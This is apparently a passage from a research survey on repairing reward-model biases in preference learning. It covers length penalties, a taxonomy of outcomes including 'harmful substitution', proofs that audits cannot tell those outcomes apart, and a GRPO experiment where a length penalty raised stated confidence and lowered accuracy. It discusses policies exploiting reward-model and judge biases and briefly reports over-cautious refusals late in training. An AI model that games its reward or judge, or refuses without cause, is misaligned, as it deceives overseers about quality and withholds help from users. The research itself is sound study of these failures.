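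DPO has a similar gap. It uses no separate reward model, but the trained policy implies a reward, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for an answer to the reference policy's. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy.

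### Six outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the repaired reward. They ask whether the repair changed average true quality, and whether it changed the average of any other spurious feature (one that adds no information about quality).

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
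|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The invented example is a harmful substitution. A repair can overcorrect because it subtracts too much, in which case a weaker version would help. It can also overcorrect because the feature it removes carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers contain more useful facts. A researcher can tell these cases apart by applying the repair at several strengths and checking whether any of them improves on the original reward.

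The outcome can also depend on the audit data the developer used to fit the repair. A length correction fitted to human labels may remove a different amount than one fitted to language-model labels.

### Why an audit can't tell these outcomes apart

In the invented example, the result depends on how often the reference policy writes each answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the optimised policy gives these averages:

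| Reference policy | Quality before repair | Quality after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| A and B 49.5% each, C 1% | 1.11 | 1.79 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Both rows have the same reward model, repair and audit, yet the repair lowers quality for one policy and raises it for the other. Adding C to the audit would show that the reward model overrates C, but not how often a particular policy will write it.

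Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, the reward is their sum, and the repair removes length. They construct four reference policies that differ only in how length is correlated with the other two. The table gives their results for $\beta = 1$ and uses 0.1 for a correlation that the proof only requires to be small and positive.

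| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length also promotes whatever tends to accompany it in a policy's answers. Removing the reward for length therefore improves quality if that policy's long answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The audit data are identical in all four cases, so any score calculated from them is too. This holds even if the audit includes every answer's true quality, and adding more prompts or features does not change this.

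Confidence falls in the two cases where it changes, although "substitution" suggests it should rise. The proof doesn't depend on the direction, because the definition counts a change either way and confidence would rise if its correlation with length were made negative.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference policy. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can strengthen or weaken optimisation without affecting accuracy.

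Audits are still useful despite the theorem. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. Accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the audit responses come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, a researcher can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to predict what the optimised policy will do. But the prediction is unreliable if the optimised policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

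A companion theorem shows that adding data from the two optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those policies' answers. Measuring true quality and deciding which features are spurious remain hard in practice.

### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a length penalty:

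$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 100 tokens lowers an answer's score by eight points. The researchers trained with $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct. Calibration error measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the policy's accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated probability than an incorrect one.

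| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks correct above incorrect | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$, it also raised stated confidence and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

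Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedges because they take up words, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers. This is plausible, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew mainly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at $\lambda = 0$ and by 43 points at $\lambda = 8$. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence accounts for the other four.

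The experiment does not show that pursuing confidence caused the loss of accuracy. A strong length penalty might have damaged free-form answering directly, and MMLU might not detect this because its answers are single letters. The experiment also did not test whether the policy refused more often, or whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training. It would be useful to penalise confident wording as well as length, since accuracy should recover if the loss came from substituting confidence for length.

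The size of the loss is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at $\lambda = 4$ could be due to chance. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other studies offer some support. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment with GRM, a simple length penalty shortened Gemma's answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66, and the length regression raised it to 0.62. Neither correction increased exclamation marks when FsfairX labelled the pairs. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, which they attributed to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

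### Testing published repairs again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length regression and Fein and colleagues' length probe. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

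For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.07 to −0.14. The answers it selected after the correction won 48.2% of length-controlled comparisons against the answers it had selected before. With the Allen Institute's model, the regression lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The probe brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the selected answers for four of them. It made the Allen Institute model's selections worse, with a win rate of 46.2% compared with 48.7% for the regression. The comparison may favour the probe, because the researchers built it from long and short answers to the same prompt and did not tune the regression for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the probe paper and the retest.

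Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes only from the retests above. Twelve others reported better answers from the repaired reward but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers a policy produced.

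The review therefore found no repair with enough evidence to count as a clean success. Most of the repairs may still work. The standard is also strict, since even a harmless change in another spurious feature prevents a clean success. For real data, though, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the measurement noise.

### How to test a repair

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several measurements for anyone who claims to have removed a bias.

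| What to measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Quality of answers from best-of-N or a short training run, before and after the repair | Overcorrection or harmful substitution |
| Length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, including features the repair did not target | Substitution |
| Correlations within each prompt as well as across all prompts | A bias that a pooled average hides |
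| Spread of the reward scores before and after | A change in how strongly the policy optimises |
| Results for at least two reference policies from different model families | A repair that helps one policy and harms another |
| Results after fitting the repair to different audit data | Dependence on who labelled the data |

They also recommend that the judge of quality use different criteria from the reward model. Otherwise, a policy that exploits the reward model could exploit the judge in the same way.

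Liu and colleagues' evaluation of BiasReducer follows several of these recommendations. It tests two policies from different families, applies both best-of-N selection and GRPO, and uses a separate judge to assess quality, verbosity and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues do not include expressed confidence in their main results, so they could have missed a shift like the one in the length-penalty experiment.

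Adding confidence to the list would still leave other features unmeasured. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise researchers who correct several biases to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured. Averages can also hide changes. If half of a policy's answers become more confident and the other half become less confident by the same amount, average confidence stays the same.

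The choice of quality measure matters just as much. In the length-penalty experiment, MMLU accuracy was slightly higher at $\lambda = 8$ than without the penalty, so a researcher who tested only MMLU would have missed the 15-point loss on TriviaQA.
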